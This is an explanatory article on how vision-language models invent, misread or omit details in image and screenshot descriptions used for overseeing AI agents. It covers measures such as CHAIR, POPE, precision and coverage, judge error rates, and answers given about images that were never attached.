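# Invented and missing details in AI-written scene descriptions used for oversight

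## What a scene description is and how it can be wrong

A scene description is text about an image, a screenshot or a piece of footage, written by a vision-language model (VLM), which takes pictures together with text and produces text. A short description is called a caption. Blind people use descriptions to find out what is on a medicine bottle, search systems index them in place of photographs, and people who oversee AI agents use them to learn what happened on a screen. An agent here is a program that carries out a task on a computer by clicking and typing. One run can produce hundreds of screenshots, and few people will look through them all. Reading a page of text instead is quicker, and it works as long as the text is right.

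### From picture to text

A typical VLM has three parts, according to the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026). A visual encoder cuts the image into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a vector (a list of numbers). It then adjusts each vector based on the others, so that each one carries some information about the whole image. A connecting part makes these vectors available to a language model, which produces the description one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text.

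Write *v* for the image vectors and *t*₁, *t*₂, … *t*ₙ for the tokens of the description. Leaving aside the user's instruction, the probability of the whole description is

p(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ | *v*) = p(*t*₁ | *v*) × p(*t*₂ | *t*₁, *v*) × … × p(*t*ₙ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁, *v*).

Every factor after the first depends on both the image and the words already written, and the finished text doesn't show which mattered more. If the text so far is "Below the amount there is a PDF", "receipt" is a likely next word almost regardless of the picture. Training alone does not fix this. Models learn by predicting the next token of example texts, so the image matters only to the extent that it makes that token easier to predict. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that this objective contains no incentive to preserve the image content in the vectors.

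A VLM's accuracy can fall as its output gets longer. In *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction*, Goel, Das and Takahashi (2026) had five VLMs list the coordinates of points in scatter plots, a task in which researchers can check every item. On real charts, 61.4% of the points from GPT-5.6 Luna were correct in the first quarter of its output and 49.1% in the last. The models list points from left to right, so the right-hand side of a chart might be harder to read. To test this, the researchers mirrored synthetic charts, which moved the same points from the end of the output to the beginning. On charts with a single series of points, all five models were less precise on the same points when they came late, by 5.8 to 23.9 percentage points.

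*Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) reports that in six models, unsupported details are most common in the middle of a long caption, where the text is becoming more informative, and that the last quarter turns generic. A good opening sentence is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the caption is good.

### Describer and reader

In oversight by description, a model (the describer) writes a text about a scene, and a reader, who may be a person or another model, draws a conclusion from the text that leads to a decision. The reader does not see the picture. An experiment in *Read Before You Use* (2026), a paper on how models use stored images, used a simple form of this arrangement. It replaced each image in a model's memory with a caption of three to six sentences, written "so that someone who cannot see it could answer questions about it". The captioning model did not know what the questions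 would be, so it had to guess which details would matter.

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy drops when questions about an image are answered from a description instead of the image itself. One model described each of 657 images, and a separate text-only model used the description to answer about 50 multiple-choice questions per image. GPT-5 answered close to 98% of the questions correctly when it could see the image, but the text-only model scored roughly 9 points lower using GPT-5's captions. On documents, which include screenshots of tax forms and financial reports, the drop for three proprietary models was between 6.7 and 10.1 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the small open model LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 1.1 points apart when they could see the image, but 17.2 points apart when the text-only model used their captions. These are 2025 models and the sizes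 of the gaps will have changed, but the results suggest that a model's score on questions about images is a poor basis for choosing it to write descriptions.

Readers cannot reliably spot a wrong description from its text alone. Suppose the describer writes the same sentence about two screens, one with a receipt and one without. Even a clever reader will reach the same conclusion about both screens and be wrong about one. Readers can catch contradictions and oddities, such as an accordion in a kitchen, but a model that picks likely words mostly invents likely things. Format checks are no better, since the wrong coordinates that Goel and colleagues found were in valid form.

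Blind users have faced this problem for years. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) asked 15 blind and low-vision people who regularly use such tools to point out unreliable claims in descriptions of deliberately difficult images. Given a single description, they flagged 0.53 claims on average and rated its reliability at 5.78 out of 7. When they instead had a summary of where nine descriptions of the same image agreed and disagreed, they flagged 2.62 and the rating fell to 3.93. Of the 24 flags on single descriptions, 13 were for lack of detail. A reader who treats vagueness as the warning sign will find a description more convincing when it contains an invented detail. Participants interviewed for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) often blamed errors on their own lighting or camera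 angle. A sighted overseer who reads only the text can't check it against the image either, but could open the screenshot.

### Three errors on one expense form

Here is a made-up example. An agent has prepared an expense claim, and a clerk must decide whether to pay it. The firm requires a receipt for every claim and a manager's signature above €500. The screenshot shows a claim form for a three-night hotel stay in Lyon. The amount field reads €840.00 and the receipt field is empty. A yellow notice across the top warns of a possible duplicate of a claim paid on 3 March. At the lower right is a blue Submit button. The clerk sees only this:

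> The screen shows an expense claim form for a three-night hotel stay in Lyon. The amount entered is €480.00. The field below the amount contains a PDF receipt. A blue Submit button is at the lower right.

The receipt is an invented detail because the description mentions it but the image doesn't show it. As a result, the clerk accepts a claim that should have been sent back for lacking a receipt. Receipts usually accompany expense forms, and this kind of co-occurrence also explains many of the invented objects in descriptions of photographs.

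The amount is a misreading. The screen shows a figure, but the description gives the wrong value, and the clerk skips the manager's signature.

The description omits the yellow notice, so the firm may pay the same hotel bill twice. Unlike the other two errors, an omission is an error only in relation to the question the reader wants answered. Someone who only wanted to know which form the agent had opened would find nothing missing.

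Chen and colleagues describe the same three kinds of error: a family picture described in a frame that is empty, "8mg" read as "6mg" or the reverse, and a medicine description that omits the warning label. Much of the literature, however, uses "hallucination" for both invented details and misreadings. Rawte, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Defining and Quantifying Visual Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, sorted errors in 2,000 captions by small, older models into eight types of hallucination. One caption mentions a building that isn't in the image, and another misreads "GIRL" on a sonogram as "julian". Rawte and colleagues rank misreadings and miscounts as the least serious types. That may be fair for the news photographs they studied, but swapping two digits on an expense form can be a serious error.

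Distinguishing the kinds of error also matters for measurement because they require different checks. A checker can establish a misreading by comparing one value with the screen, but establishing an invention requires showing that the thing is nowhere in the picture. A reference list is not enough to show this, because a description can mention something real that the list lacks. *Omni-Captioner* (2025), a paper on detailed captions for video with sound, gives this as the reason its own test cannot reliably measure wholly invented content.

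### Precision and coverage

Precision is the share of a description's claims that are true. Coverage, which many papers call recall, is the share of relevant facts that the description conveys correctly. Two of the four sentences about the expense form are true, so precision is 50%. Four facts matter to the clerk: what the claim is for, the amount, the empty receipt field and the duplicate notice. The description correctly conveys one of them, so coverage is 25%. The sentence about the Submit button raises precision without changing coverage.

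A describer can raise either precision or coverage by sacrificing the other. Cutting the description down to its first sentence raises precision to 100% but leaves coverage at 25%. A long description that gives all four facts correctly among six false claims has 100% coverage but 40% precision.

Real models show a trade-off between inventing details and omitting them. *VALOR-EVAL* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extends CHAIR, an older measure of invented objects, by scoring captions on both faithfulness and coverage. Faithfulness, or precision, is the share of the features a caption mentions that are correct. Coverage is the share of the features listed by human annotators that the caption gets right. A vaguer word, such as "clothes" for a dress, earns credit for faithfulness but not for coverage, so a model can raise its faithfulness score by being vague. Emu2 scored 75.0% on faithfulness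 and 8.1% on coverage, while GPT-4V scored 54.6% and 28.0%. Both models are long out of date, but *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) shows the same trade-off. It describes a training method that counts invented claims and missing facts separately, with an adjustable penalty for serious errors. With no extra penalty, captions averaged 2.18 invented claims and 0.49 missing facts. With the strongest penalty, they averaged 1.32 and 0.92. Training with one overall score instead taught the model to write less.

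A claim that a model "hallucinates less" means little without a measure of its coverage, or how much of what is in the scene it mentions. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) finds that most existing remedies raise precision but noticeably lower recall. Conversely, *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) warns against using a coverage test to detect invention, since wordy models mention more of the targets and so look more truthful than they are.

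Asking for more words helps only up to a point. Yang and colleagues found that increasing the average caption length from 21 words to 317 raised scores by about 34 points, while a further increase to 471 words added 0.35. Omissions are also harder to catch than inventions. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, two AI judges checked the same captions, and their counts correlated at 0.54 for invented claims but only 0.33 for missing facts. One judge found 0.80 missing facts per caption when it had a human-written caption for comparison and 0.44 when it didn't, although it was given the image both times.

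### Error rates for judges and monitors

Descriptions feed decisions, and decisions need measures of their own. A judge is a model that decides from the record of an agent's run whether the agent did its task. Suppose, to take made-up numbers again, that a judge looks at 100 runs:

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 40 successful runs | 30 | 10 |
| 60 failed runs | 6 | 54 |

The false-success rate is the share of failed runs that the judge passes, here 6 of 60, or 10%. The missed-success rate is the share of successful runs that it rejects, here 10 of 40, or 25%. The false-success rate is different from the share of passed runs that had failed, which is 6 of 36, or 17%. Some papers confuse the two. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a false-positive rate of 0.27 for an older set of labelled runs, but this is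 the share of failures among runs that annotators had accepted as successes, 8 of 30.

The judge in the table is right on 84 runs out of 100. Some of that agreement would arise by luck, and Cohen's kappa removes it. If *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement to expect by chance, then

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*).

The judge passes 36% of runs and the true success rate is 40%. By chance, both would be "success" in 0.36 × 0.40 = 0.144 of cases and both would be "failure" in 0.64 × 0.60 = 0.384. The expected chance agreement, *pₑ*, is therefore 0.528, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.528) / 0.472, or about 0.66. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If only 10 of 100 runs succeeded, a judge that rejects everything would agree with the truth 90% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

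This is why raw agreement misleads when successes are rare. Rosset and colleagues' verifier agreed with human labels on 81% of runs in one set, with a kappa of 0.64, and on 88% in another, with a kappa of 0.58. The verifier's error rates imply that well over half the runs in the first set had succeeded, but only about one in six in the second. Human annotators on the second set reached a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57 with each other. In *OSCAR* (2026), a paper on simulated robot video, GPT-5 judged 100 real robot clips and matched the human verdict on 78. It judged 10% of the failures to be successes and missed about a third of the successes. Half the clips showed successes, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa works out to 0.56.

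A monitor's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs or scenes that it flags. If a camera system flags 20 of 1,000 harmless clips in a week, the rate is 2%. If the system also flags four of the five break-ins that week, 20 of its 24 alerts are still false.

"False positive" means different things in agent judging and security monitoring. In papers on agent judging, a positive verdict means success, so a false positive is a failed run that the judge accepted. In security monitoring, a positive is an alert, so a false positive is a harmless event that triggered one, and the dangerous error is the false negative. Chen and colleagues use the term in the security sense, for correct claims that participants flagged by mistake. *OSReward* (2026), a test of judges for computer-using agents, uses "false successes" instead, which avoids this ambiguity. A supplier's promise of "under 1% false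 positives" may mean that almost no failures are accepted, or that almost no harmless events raise an alert, in which case the system could still miss every harmful event.

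## Photographs: objects invented because they usually appear together

The receipt on the made-up expense form is the kind of error that researchers first counted in captions of photographs. Captioning programs repeatedly mentioned objects that are common in a type of scene but were not in the picture, such as a sink in a kitchen or a surfboard on a beach. Photographs suit this research because large public collections come with lists of what each picture contains. Most of these experiments use MSCOCO, a set of everyday photographs with human-written captions and labels for 80 kinds of objects.

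### CHAIR and the captioning programs of 2018

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It has two forms, one for objects and one for captions:

CHAIRᵢ = (mentioned objects that are absent from the image) / (all objects mentioned)

CHAIRₛ = (captions with at least one absent object) / (all captions)

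A program maps the words of a caption to the 80 kinds, so that "player" counts as a person, and compares them with a list of objects known to be in the image. The list combines the labels with the objects named in the human captions. Both sources are necessary because the label "dining table" doesn't cover a coffee table, which people also call a table, and people leave many things out of their captions.

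One program wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" about a photograph with no bench. One of the three objects in the caption is absent, so its CHAIRᵢ is 1/3. Suppose the program also writes three captions that mention six objects in total, all present. Across the four captions, one of the nine objects mentioned is absent, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/9 (11%). One of the four captions mentions an absent object, so CHAIRₛ is 1/4 (25%). CHAIR would not count an invented accordion, because accordions are not among the 80 kinds of object it covers.

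The programs in the study put an absent object into 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions. These programs are long obsolete, but the study's findings about causes still matter. Almost every program invented dining tables more than any other object, often after the word "sitting". Programs tended to add a laptop to captions about cats and a chair to captions about dogs. The usual scores did little to prevent this. On CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions, the caption with the bench scored 0.87, while another program's caption that stopped at the cell phone scored 0.54. When developers trained one program to maximise CIDEr, the share of its captions with an absent object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

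Rohrbach and colleagues built two comparison models to find out whether such errors came from misreading the image or from learned word patterns. One predicted objects from the image alone, and the other predicted the next word from the previous words alone. For example, the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" described a plate with no fork. The image-only model's top predictions were a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the language-only model's top prediction for the last word was "fork". Across several versions of one captioning program, those that invented more objects tended to make errors like the language-only model's, while those that invented fewer tended to make errors like the image-only model's.

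Another test changed the training data, using a division of MSCOCO in which the pairs of objects in the test captions never appeared together in the training captions. In this test, the program that had put absent objects into 8.4% of its captions did so in 11.3%. A program that relied only on the image would have had less trouble with unfamiliar combinations.

### POPE: questions about absent objects

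Five years later, Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, applied CHAIR to five early VLMs and found that its scores varied with the wording of the prompt. LLaVA mentioned an absent object in 32.7% of its answers when asked for "a short caption" and in 62.7% when asked for "a brief description". The average length also rose, from 64 words to 91.

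Some of that rise occurs simply because longer answers mention more objects. If each mentioned object has a 5% chance of being invented, independently of the others, a caption with three objects has a 14% chance of containing an invention and one with fifteen has a 54% chance. But LLaVA's CHAIRᵢ also rose, from 10.5% to 18.8%, so each object mentioned in the longer answers was more likely to be invented.

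Li and colleagues therefore replaced captions with yes/no questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), asks six questions about each of 500 photographs, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. It chooses the absent objects in one of three ways. "Random" selection takes any absent object, "popular" takes the absent objects that are most common in the whole collection, and "adversarial" takes those that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture. For a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, random selection might choose a giraffe, popular a car, and adversarial a laptop.

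| Selection of absent objects | InstructBLIP: accuracy | InstructBLIP: "yes" to absent objects | MiniGPT-4: accuracy | MiniGPT-4: "yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.7% | 16% | 77.8% | 27% |
| Popular | 81.4% | 31% | 68.3% | 46% |
| Adversarial | 74.4% | 45% | 66.6% | 50% |

The "yes" columns can be calculated from the published figures because half of the questions are about objects that are present. They show the effect more clearly than accuracy does. InstructBLIP recognised about 93% of present objects throughout, so all of its loss in accuracy came from saying "yes" to absent ones. It did this nearly three times as often when the absent objects were ones that usually appear with those in the picture. The other three models answered "yes" to at least 95% of all questions, so their scores are useless for this comparison.

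Both co-occurrence and plain frequency seem to contribute to these errors, and the balance varies by model. Moving from popular objects to companions added 14 percentage points for InstructBLIP but only four for MiniGPT-4, so most of MiniGPT-4's errors involved common objects in general. A tally of invented objects in captions also suggests that frequency matters. In photographs that contained a dining table, the ten kinds of object that most often accompany dining tables made up 56% to 66% of four models' inventions, but over all photographs, the ten most common kinds made up 42% to 55%.

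POPE also doesn't alter the picture, so it can't rule out other explanations for the invented objects. A kitchen may contain something that looks like a sink. Some objects counted as absent may even be in the picture under another name, like the coffee table that lacks a "dining table" label.

### Causal-HalBench: swapping one object

Changing only the companion object separates these explanations. *Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at the AAAI conference, does this with an image generator. One of its original photographs shows a person with a backpack on skis. The researchers' program selected the person to replace and listed objects that seldom appear with skis. Google's Gemini model picked a bear from the list, and the generator painted a bear over the person. After discarding poor results by hand, the researchers had 757 original photographs, 1,387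 edited ones and 9,709 questions.

They measured three things:

- **Absent companions.** Neither version contains a snowboard, which often appears with people. If the person had suggested a snowboard to the model, replacing the person should make a false "yes" rarer.
- **Remaining objects.** The skis are in both versions. If the model had relied on the person to recognise them, it should now miss them more often.
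- **The new object.** The bear is in the edited version only, and the measure is how often the model denies it.

| Model | False "yes" to absent companions, original → edited | Loss of accuracy on remaining objects (points) | Denials of the new object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 24.8% → 14.6% | 5.4 | 7.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 27.6% → 20.5% | 2.8 | 29.3% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 21.9% → 19.1% | 3.2 | 14.9% |
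| GPT-4o | 9.0% → 7.5% | 3.6 | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 18.9% → 17.8% | 4.5 | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.4% → 1.9% | 1.8 | 27.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.6% → 12.3% | 8.1 | 21.4% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 6.3% → 6.0% | 3.8 | 14.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 5.2% → 5.0% | 3.6 | 14.4% |

The figures on absent companions are the best evidence here that co-occurrence causes inventions. False answers became rarer in all nine models when a companion object was absent. Removing one companion eliminated two-fifths of the false answers in Kimi-VL and about a quarter in InternVL2.5, but in the other seven models the change was under three percentage points. These figures probably understate the effect of co-occurrence, because the rest of the scene stays in place, and snow and skis also suggest a snowboard. Still, they are too weak to show that co-occurrence explains most inventions in current models.

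The other two measures are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may damage the objects around the one it replaces, which would make skis harder to recognise for reasons unrelated to people. The generator may also paint a bear badly, although an automatic check found that the painted areas resembled the new object more than the old one on average.

The benchmark counts a denial that the bear is present as a hallucination, although it is closer to an omission. If co-occurrence causes these denials, it can make a model leave out an unusual object as well as invent a usual one. That would be a problem for oversight, where the unusual object is often the one that matters.

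Xu and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more susceptible, citing Qwen2.5-VL's many denials. But a general leaning towards "no" would explain both those denials and the model's other results. Qwen2.5-VL has the smallest loss on remaining objects and one of the lowest rates of false "yes" answers. It also recognised only 70% of the remaining objects in the original photographs, while most models recognised over 80%.

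Yes/no tests also poorly predict what a model will write. Xu and colleagues ran POPE on seven of the models and also asked them for brief descriptions of the benchmark's images. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest POPE accuracy, at 88.7%, but also the highest share of descriptions containing an absent object, at 68.2%. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 88.4% on POPE, and only 19.3% of its descriptions contained an absent object. In 2023, Li and colleagues had found a close match between answers and captions. None of the 1,303 objects for which InstructBLIP had answered "no" appeared in its captions. However, those captions averaged about eight words, which left little room for a contradiction.

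### Other causes of invention

Weak visual detail can itself cause a model to invent objects. Rohrbach and colleagues tested the parts of one captioning program separately. When they replaced its grid of image features, which records what is where, with a single summary of the whole picture, the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the picture rose from 14.2% to 25.7%. With less visual detail, a model relies more on patterns it learned in training.

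A model may also have the detail and make little use of it. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (Jana, Mittal and Singh, 2026) examined 500 captions by the older model LLaVA-1.5-7B. The study sorted about 3,000 object words into nine groups by attention, the weight the model gave to the image while writing each word. About 28% of the objects in the group with the least attention were invented, compared with 9% to 12% in the groups with more.

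The researchers then raised the model's attention to the image whenever it fell below a threshold. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object dropped from 47.8% to 40.0%, while the share of real objects that the captions mentioned fell only from 78.9% to 77.3%. Low attention to the image is therefore part of the cause, but most of the faulty captions remained.

An invented object can also lead to more invented objects. In another experiment, Rohrbach and colleagues barred a program from using words for absent objects and compared its captions with the unrestricted ones. After an invented word, the rest of the sentence differed 47.3% of the time. An invented cat could lead to an invented chair, and an invented dog to a frisbee. The false object becomes context for the words that follow, so objects that usually appear together can be invented together.

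Longer outputs give models more chances to invent objects this way. In the 2018 captions, invented objects appeared, on average, at the sixth word of nine. The mirrored-chart experiment by Goel and colleagues showed that late position alone can lower accuracy, although *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* found the most unsupported details in the middle of long captions. Earlier conversation may have a similar effect. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) reports that without the conversation history, the hallucination rate stayed nearly flat, at 21% to 25% per turn after the first turn. It concludes that long contexts make models more prone to invention, perhaps because their attention to the image weakens. Language habits are strong enough that some models describe a picture they never received, and in video the same habits lead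 models to link actions to settings.

Training can also teach models to invent details. In *ReflectCAP*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained two small VLMs on 9,647 detailed captions written by people. The share of true statements in the models' descriptions fell from 68.3% to 57.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 64.1% to 58.2% for InternVL3.5-4B. This is probably because people mention details that the models can't make out, so the models learn to state such details whether or not they see them. Training on machine-written captions of the same images instead slightly raised the share of true statements in both models.

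### Error rates in long descriptions by newer models

Min and colleagues also asked eight models from 2025 to describe 400 images in detail. An automatic checker split each description into single statements and compared them with the image and a human-written description. Coverage is the share of prepared questions about the image that a reader could answer correctly from the description alone.

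| Model | True statements | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.6% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.2% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.9% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.3% | 69.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 72.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 71.9% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.3% | 57.9% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 64.1% | 54.9% |

Between a sixth and a third of the statements failed the check. These figures count wrong colours and counts as well as invented objects, so they should not be compared with CHAIR scores. The table does not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

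Newer models do not do better on every test. Qwen3-VL-8B beats the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B in both columns above. But in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-VL-8B gave wrong answers to 14.0% of questions about whether objects were present, compared with 9.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the same study, GPT-5.2 hallucinated more than GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. These results come from answers to questions, which may reveal little about a model's descriptions, as the comparison between InternVL2.5 and LLaVA-OneVision shows.

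*ClaimDiff-RL* reports false claims by a model built from Qwen3-VL-32B and trained further on captions. The model wrote descriptions of 200 to 300 words for 160 images. Of these descriptions, 111 contained at least one false claim, and the average was 1.52 per description. That seems very low compared with the 21% of statements that the original Qwen3-VL-32B got wrong, since a description of that length can easily contain dozens of statements.

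The extra training, the different images and the way errors were counted may each explain some of the gap. The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* examines only the points where a description differs from a human-written one, and it gives the description the benefit of the doubt when the image is unclear. Human experts who reviewed about 300 of the judge's labels agreed with 87% of them. A published error rate for descriptions is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a claim and who decided which claims were false.

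*HalluCXR* (2026) tested more recent proprietary models on chest X-rays. A keyword search for unsupported findings gave hallucination rates of 71.1% for GPT-5.1 and 71.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Keyword matching is crude and reading X-rays is a specialist's task, so these rates are weak evidence about everyday photographs such as street scenes. They do show that long, fluent descriptions by recent models can still contain errors more often than not when the subject is difficult.

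### Fewer inventions, more omissions

Developers who respond to such rates by penalising false claims risk teaching the model to write less. This happened to the model that *ClaimDiff-RL* trained with one overall score, even though the judge was instructed to reward coverage as well as accuracy. On a separate captioning test, the model's score for the number of objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1 out of 100.

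The method that *ClaimDiff-RL* proposes breaks the mark into parts. The judge receives the image, the model's caption and a reference caption by another model. It lists the points on which the captions differ, checks each against the image and records any error on either side. The reference is only a source of things to check, since it can be wrong too. In the main version, the reward for the caption is

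R = 1/2 − (E_A − E_B) / (2 × W × D),

where E_A is the weighted number of errors in the model's caption, E_B the same for the reference, D the number of differences and W the largest weight. False claims normally carry the largest weight, omissions a middle one and faults of style the smallest.

Suppose a photograph shows four chairs, the reference mentions four, and a caption differs from the reference only on this point. With equal weights of 1, the caption gets a reward of 0 whether it mentions three chairs or leaves them out, so the model gains nothing by omitting them. With the default weights of 1, 1.25 and 1.6, the false count still gets 0, but leaving out the chairs now gets 1/2 − 1.25/3.2, or 0.11. This small advantage was enough to change what the model wrote. With the default weights, captions averaged 1.60 false claims and 0.76 missing facts, between the results for equal weights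 and for the strongest penalty. The trade-off between false claims and missing facts remains, but a developer can use the weights to choose a balance and see how many of each it produces.

A model can also avoid being caught in an error by writing vaguely, because a caption that mentions "possibly a chair" is hard to prove wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* allows one such phrase per 90 words and cuts the reward by about 10% for each additional one. This reduced hedging from 1.75 phrases per 100 words to 0.89.

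The same trade-off appears without any training. Min and colleagues compared several ways of getting better descriptions from a finished model. One showed the model three human-written captions. Another used CapMAS, an existing system that looks for false statements and removes them. Their own method, ReflectCAP, starts with 30 images that have human-written captions. The model describes the images, and further calls to the same model list what it invented and what it left out. ReflectCAP condenses these lists into at most five notes on what to avoid, such as "Do not infer object colors when they are ambiguous," and at most five on what to include. For each new image, the model writes a separate description using each set of notes, then merges the two. Where they conflict, the merged version follows the more cautious description.

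| Method | GPT-4.1-nano: true / coverage | InternVL3.5-38B: true / coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 78.9% / 62.6% | 72.5% / 57.8% |
| Three human examples | 77.1% / 67.1% | 63.2% / 62.1% |
| CapMAS | 83.1% / 57.2% | 78.6% / 57.5% |
| ReflectCAP | 78.0% / 67.2% | 73.7% / 64.2% |

With GPT-4.1-nano, CapMAS raised accuracy by about four points but lowered coverage by more than five. With InternVL3.5-38B, it raised accuracy by six points with almost no loss of coverage, so removing false statements does not always reduce coverage much. Human examples increased both coverage and invented details in InternVL3.5-38B's descriptions, as the training experiment would suggest.

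ReflectCAP raised coverage in both models but left accuracy about the same, so it is better understood as a remedy for omissions than for inventions. With GPT-4.1-nano, it barely beat the three examples. Keeping the two jobs separate did matter. When the researchers put all the notes into one request, every model they tried did worse, and InternVL3.5-4B's share of true statements fell from 66.6% to 55.8%.

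The notes also helped with other images. On a sample of 200 from *CaptionQA*, which tests whether a text-only reader can answer questions from a description, GPT-4.1-mini's score rose from 74.5% to 81.8%. But the notes list what a model usually leaves out, such as railings or shadows, so they do less to prevent it from omitting a detail that matters in only one picture, like the yellow notice on the expense form.

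## The missing image: descriptions of pictures the model never received

VLMs can invent a whole scene from learned patterns, as well as a single object. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs questions about images without attaching any, and the models usually answered as if they could see one. The researchers call this a mirage, an answer that describes nonexistent visual content without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image is missing. The invented receipt on the expense form was a false detail about a real screenshot, but in a mirage every visual detail is invented because there is no image. The answer can still turn out to be correct.

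### The Phantom-0 test

Phantom-0 consists of 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, handwriting, licence plates and circuit diagrams. One question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" Asadi and colleagues sent each question through the developers' APIs with no image and no further instructions. GPT-5 then checked whether each answer mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of answers that did neither, so it would also include an evasive answer with no visual detail.

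The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described absent images more than 60% of the time on average. Evaluation prompts often tell models to base their statements on the visual evidence. Adding an instruction of this kind raised this mirage rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

Chat apps detected the missing image more often than the programming interfaces did, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" largely removed the difference. Automated pipelines use the programming interfaces, and some add a similar line. The apps can fail too. In *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, Gangwar (2026) asked the ChatGPT and Gemini apps to restore a photo without attaching one, and both generated pictures.

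### Invented licence plates and diagnoses

The answers were often very specific, so a reader watching for vagueness would have had no warning. Gemini 3 Pro reported the number BYR 3342 on a Texas licence plate and exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, each citing textbook features of that tissue.

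Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose medical images it had not received, 200 times for each of five kinds of image. The model diagnosed a disease more often than it reported normal findings or refused. Heart attacks, melanoma and carcinoma, all of which need urgent attention, were among the most common diagnoses. The test covered only one model, and the prompt claimed that an image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", which may have encouraged the model to find something wrong.

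Mirages can also be reassuring. In a full report answering one of the chest X-ray questions, GPT-5 reported no acute abnormality. In monitoring, a false all-clear is more dangerous than an invented disease or break-in, which at least prompts someone to look. If the screenshot of the expense form fails to upload, the clerk may still get a description of a complete, ordinary form.

### Being told to guess

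Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks without the accompanying images. One version of the prompt didn't mention that the image was missing. The other said so and asked for a best guess with a reason. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it was lower in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

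Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model told to guess cautiously uses the obvious clues in the question, while a model that proceeds as if there were an image builds a plausible picture, drawing on subtler patterns in how such questions are written. They stress that they infer this from behaviour and have not identified the mechanism. Asking for a guess and a reason could also have affected accuracy by itself. Either way, telling the model that the image is missing doesn't reproduce what happens when an upload fails.

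### Benchmark scores without images

Models can score well on visual benchmarks without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues define the mirage score as

mirage score = (accuracy without images) / (accuracy with images).

On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 456 of 1,042 questions (43.8%) correctly without images. With images it scored 61.5%, so its mirage score, the share of its accuracy that it kept without images, is 71%. On average, four models tested on six benchmarks kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images.

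That average includes lucky guesses, and one of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions. A model that scored 70% on it with images would get a mirage score of 71% by guessing at random without them. The mirage score also varies between models. In the counts the study gives for a later step, Gemini 3 Pro answered only 335 of the MicroVQA questions correctly without images, so its accuracy was less than half of what it was with them.

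The result does show that a high score is poor evidence that a model can interpret images. Asadi and colleagues provided stronger evidence of this by training a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the images removed. It beat the leading VLMs and the average radiologist on benchmark questions it had not seen in training.

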